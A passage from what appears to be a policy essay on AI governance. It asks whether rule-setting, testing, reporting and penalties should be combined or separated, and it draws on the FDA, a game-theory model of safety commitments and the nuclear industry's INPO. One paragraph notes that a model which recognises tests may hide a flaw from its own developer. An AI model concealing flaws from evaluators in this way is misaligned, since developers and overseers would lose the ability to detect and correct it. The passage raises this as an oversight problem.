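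The rating is one analyst's judgement. Most of the 1,250 or more devices the FDA had authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none of the devices used generative AI. The FDA's record therefore supports combining functions when companies have a legal duty to cooperate and reviewers understand the product, but neither condition holds reliably for frontier models.

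### The cost of breaking a promise

Combining tests with penalties can also change whether a promise is worth keeping. Suppose a developer has promised to delay releasing a model until it fixes any serious flaws. A delay would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales. If it releases the model anyway and someone discovers the breach, it would lose $200 million in fines and cancelled contracts.

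- At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million. This is less than the cost of the delay, so the promise fails.
- At a 40% chance, the expected loss is 0.4 × $200 million = $80 million, so the promise holds.

In general, a promise holds when

p × L > D

where p is the chance of discovery, L is the loss if someone discovers the breach and D is the cost of keeping the promise. The break-even point is p = D / L, or 25% in this example.

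Tests and audits raise p, while penalties raise L. Even an excellent evaluator may not be enough if the consequences are mild. With a 40% chance of discovery but a loss of only $100 million, the expected loss is $40 million, and the developer still gains by breaking its promise. Competition weakens the incentive to comply by raising D. If a rival's launch made the delay cost $150 million, the developer would keep the original promise only if the chance of discovery were above 75%.

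The calculation assumes that the developer knows these figures, cares only about its average financial result and avoids the whole delay by breaking its promise. If discovery also forced the developer to withdraw the model and accept the delay, the total loss would be $250 million and the break-even point would fall to 20%. Staff who object to the breach might also refuse to take part or might report it to a regulator, which would make the developer more likely to keep its promise.

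The formula has two more important omissions. It leaves out harm to the public, so a developer could profit from a breach that cost everyone else billions. It also assumes that the developer knows when it is breaking its promise. A model that recognises tests may hide a flaw from its developer, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A penalty cannot deter a breach that the developer doesn't know about, though it can encourage the developer to look harder for breaches.

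### A model of voluntary commitments in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study how sanctions affect safety promises when developers race each other. Two developers compete for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. Skipping them also creates a risk, r, of a disaster that wipes out that developer's gains.

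If both developers are careless, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − r. Carelessness therefore gives them more on average when s × (1 − r) is greater than 1. In the main simulations s is 1.5, so this happens when r is below about 33%.

The calculation changes when a developer doesn't know whether its rival is careful or careless. Suppose the two are equally likely, and ignore the small gains along the way. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. In both cases it wins s times as fast but has only a 1 − r chance of keeping what it wins. Caution is the better choice only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%.

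Between 33% and 78%, both developers would gain if both were careful, but each has a reason to cut corners. Han and colleagues added commitments to see whether they could solve this dilemma. A commitment takes effect only if both developers sign it, and there are five strategies:

- Sign, be careful if the other developer also signs, and never punish a cheat.
- Sign, be careful if the other developer also signs, and punish it if it cheats.
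- Sign and cheat.
- Refuse to sign but be careful anyway.
- Refuse to sign and openly skip precautions.

Punishment slows down a developer that cheats. If the other developer imposes the punishment, that developer slows down too, whereas an outside institution can punish without being in the race. In the simulation, 100 developers meet in pairs, tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try another strategy at random.

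Commitments with sanctions reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone without discouraging it in the low-risk zone, where speed is beneficial in the model. Punishing every careless developer, even those that had made no commitment, often suppressed risk-taking in the low-risk zone as well. Commitments avoided this because developers that refused to sign faced no punishment. These refusers didn't take over the dilemma zone because signers also skipped precautions when competing against them, so refusers gained no head start. When punishment was weak or burdensome for the punisher, some signers that broke their commitments survived.

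The conditional strategy resembles Anthropic's 2026 policy, in which the company promises less restraint when rivals are careless. But Anthropic has no way to slow down a competitor that breaks its word, and no institution does this on Anthropic's behalf.

Several simplifications limit how well the model applies to real pledges. It has no term for the chance of discovery, so a signer that cheats another signer can always be punished. It covers only agreements between two developers, and the paper leaves larger groups to future work. Because punishing a cheat also harms the punisher, each company in a group of six might wait for another to do it. Signers in the model also cannot withdraw partway through a race, whereas companies can withdraw from most AI pledges.

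The paper's most serious limitation is that it assumes a careless developer loses its gains in a disaster but bystanders aren't harmed. In the main simulations, even a 30% chance of disaster is low enough for speed to be the preferred outcome. This may be reasonable for a failed product, but it would be absurd for an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic. The paper is better evidence that promises need sanctions than that low-risk developers should be free not to make them. It also doesn't show that a single body is better than peer enforcement, because punishment by peers and by an institution gave similar results.

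### The case for separating

A body that writes a rule has a reason to avoid tests that could show the rule to be useless. Several developers' own frameworks fit this argument because they had no provision for drawing out a model's full abilities. CAICT drafts pledges and tests models but doesn't use its tests to check the pledges. AISI published the errors that led to its July incident, which shows that a tester can be candid about its own mistakes. But AISI writes no rules for developers, so it had no such rule to defend.

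A tester given the power to punish companies could also lose its voluntary access. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies grant access one release at a time, usually under non-disclosure agreements. No tester is known to have lost access because it gained this power. AISI and METR kept their access after publishing unwelcome findings, but neither could impose a penalty, so their experience doesn't show whether a tester that could would keep its access. The EU's AI Office can impose penalties, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, which is slight evidence that companies volunteer less information to a regulator.

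A body funded by its members may set softer standards, a complaint that critics also make about FINRA. The Frontier Model Forum's loose rules for members are consistent with this concern, though its research fund has supported some critical work. Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it had to accept Anthropic's redactions to get access to the evidence.

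Testing also requires some secrecy, which can conflict with public reporting. The White House's 30-day review is the clearest case. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, as of August 2026, the administration had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. Only selected companies would know the details. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

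The government has a good reason to hide test questions, but that reason doesn't cover everything in a framework. SecureBio keeps some questions private but publishes its test settings and the limits on its access. A government reviewer could likewise publish its criteria for a serious finding without revealing how to produce one.

### How the American nuclear industry inspects itself

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, has combined all four functions for decades. INPO describes its methods in a section it wrote for *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO has 22 members, including every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and their dues fund most of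 its budget of about $110 million.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. In a full review, 18 to 25 experts, some from other plants, watch operators respond to simulated emergencies and compare the plant with industry standards. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the findings to the company's chief executive. A smaller team visits between full reviews.

INPO also learns from events between inspections:

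1. A plant reports an event, within six business days if it is urgent.
2. INPO analyses it and may issue recommendations. Those at the top two levels are compulsory for all members.
3. Inspectors check at each plant whether the response worked.

For example, in 2016 INPO noticed a rise in events involving basic operator skills. It made more than 20 visits over the next two years to find the causes and issued compulsory recommendations. INPO says performance then improved. The same organisation found a problem, wrote a standard and checked whether members followed it.

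The scores are confidential, but chief executives see one another's. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive who called the annual meetings "management by embarrassment". INPO's president praised the best companies and then discussed the problems of the worst in front of their peers. Low scores can also raise a member's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

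If a company doesn't respond, INPO can approach its board and eventually suspend its membership. In the 1980s, repeated inspections found poor management at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. After the company resisted, an industry panel criticised its leaders so harshly that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms. But the NRC had also ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, so peer pressure was not the only reason for the change.

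The NRC can observe some INPO inspections if the plant's owner agrees, and it uses operating data that INPO collects. INPO first tells the company when it finds something the company must report to the NRC. If the company doesn't report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. This arrangement lets plant staff speak fairly freely without letting the company conceal a violation.

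INPO's early experience supports two of the arguments for separation. At first it sent inspection reports to the whole industry, but it worded them very cautiously because chief executives worried about the risks they posed. It later gave each report only to the plant's owner, which INPO's chief executive said made discussions more candid. Industry control had softened the criticism, and secrecy restored some of the candour, to the public's detriment.

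### Evidence that the inspections worked

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that the risk of unplanned outages fell, most of all at the plants that had been least reliable. Plants produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Fewer unplanned outages are good evidence of better maintenance and management, though a plant that rarely breaks down is not necessarily safe from a rare disaster.

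Other changes could explain much of the improvement. The NRC revised its own oversight after the accident, and companies standardised their procedures. The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, which put more plants under experienced managers. Regulators and electricity markets also began to reward owners for keeping plants running. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gave most of the credit to plant owners' teams.

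INPO probably helped, because it found specific weaknesses and got at least one reluctant company to correct them. The evidence doesn't show how much of the overall gain it caused, or that it would have worked without the NRC.

### Conditions that AI lacks

After Three Mile Island, a Detroit Edison executive told other nuclear executives that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee". Other fuels could replace nuclear power, so the public could abandon the whole industry after one accident. Taylor and Wolak argue that this shared danger encouraged companies to police one another, and that banks felt less of it because governments considered finance essential.

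AI is probably closer to finance, since many businesses depend on it and governments see it as a source of national power. A disaster might hurt the responsible developer and help its rivals. Some executives also reject shared responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg believes each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

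The NRC can refuse a licence or close a plant, and in 2012 it had about 4,000 employees. No American agency has comparable powers over frontier AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that when Trump signed the White House accord, he told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. If a member of an AI version of INPO ignored a dangerous finding, the organisation would have no regulator with such powers to report it to.

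AI developers also have no mutual insurer that receives inspection reports and adjusts premiums based on them. Such an insurer could help with ordinary accidents but would not make developers bear the full cost of a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that even in the nuclear industry, American law caps liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

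Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and equipment failures, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI capabilities change so quickly that what pre-release tests need to measure keeps changing. An accurate score could become misleading within months.

Competition also discourages candour. When INPO began, regulators limited what most nuclear plants could earn, so owners gained little by cutting corners to produce more. Taylor and Wolak warned that this protection weakened as plants began selling power on open markets. Electricity that cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to produce could sell for $3,000 during a shortage, which would tempt an owner to postpone a safety shutdown. AI developers face a similar temptation whenever a rival is about to release a better model.

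Even INPO has trouble with new competitors: several nuclear startups were reluctant to join in April 2026, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The frontier AI industry's small size is an advantage, but the plan for SAFA does not include Meta or Chinese developers. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for oil drilling but saw the industry's fragmentation as an obstacle. Petroleum News reports that the commission also called the history of self-regulation "highly checkered" and considered government oversight essential.

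The Three Mile Island accident also helped INPO persuade its members. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after serious incidents. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of new drugs after a 1937 poisoning killed more than 100 people. But aviation leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought commercial flying could not reach its potential without them. AI companies that want hospitals and banks as customers have a similar commercial reason to accept outside checks before a disaster.

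### Three possible designs

The table compares three ways to organise the functions, using the example of an evaluator that finds a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Design | What happens next | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | The same leaders interpret the rule and decide the penalty | Fast decisions and quick changes to outdated rules | Leaders can hide a bad test or a bad rule |
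| Separate bodies with defined links | The evaluator sends the finding to a regulator by a deadline, and the regulator decides | Each body can expose the other's mistakes | Findings can arrive late or get lost between them |
| One body with internal separation | Testing staff report to an independent panel inside the body | Shared expertise with some protection from pressure | One board may still control both budgets |

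A single body works best when it has legal powers and secure public funding, as the FDA does. SAFA would have neither. If it set a weak biological threshold, tested models against it and announced that they had all passed, outsiders would have little chance of noticing the weakness.

Internal separation would be a practical improvement for SAFA because its founders could introduce it without a new law. Similarly, INPO's staff evaluate each plant's training programmes, but the independent National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them and can put a plant on probation. SAFA could create a comparable panel, with no company representatives, to qualify auditors and rule on their findings. The panel would be less independent if SAFA's founders could cut its budget or replace its members after an unwelcome decision.

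Separate bodies for each function suit frontier AI best, provided someone specifies how they are linked. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends separating safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation from the start, with an engineering body such as MLCommons providing the infrastructure to every evaluator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites civil aviation as another model, because organisations there must report safety incidents and authorities share the information.

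In the biological weapon example, the evaluator could tell the developer immediately and give it two days to notify the regulator. If the developer didn't, the evaluator would do so itself, as INPO would with the NRC. The regulator would then have another five days to decide whether the release can go ahead and publish its decision, keeping the dangerous details secret. The evaluator would never impose a penalty. If a developer refused access, the regulator would need the legal power to delay the release until the test was complete.
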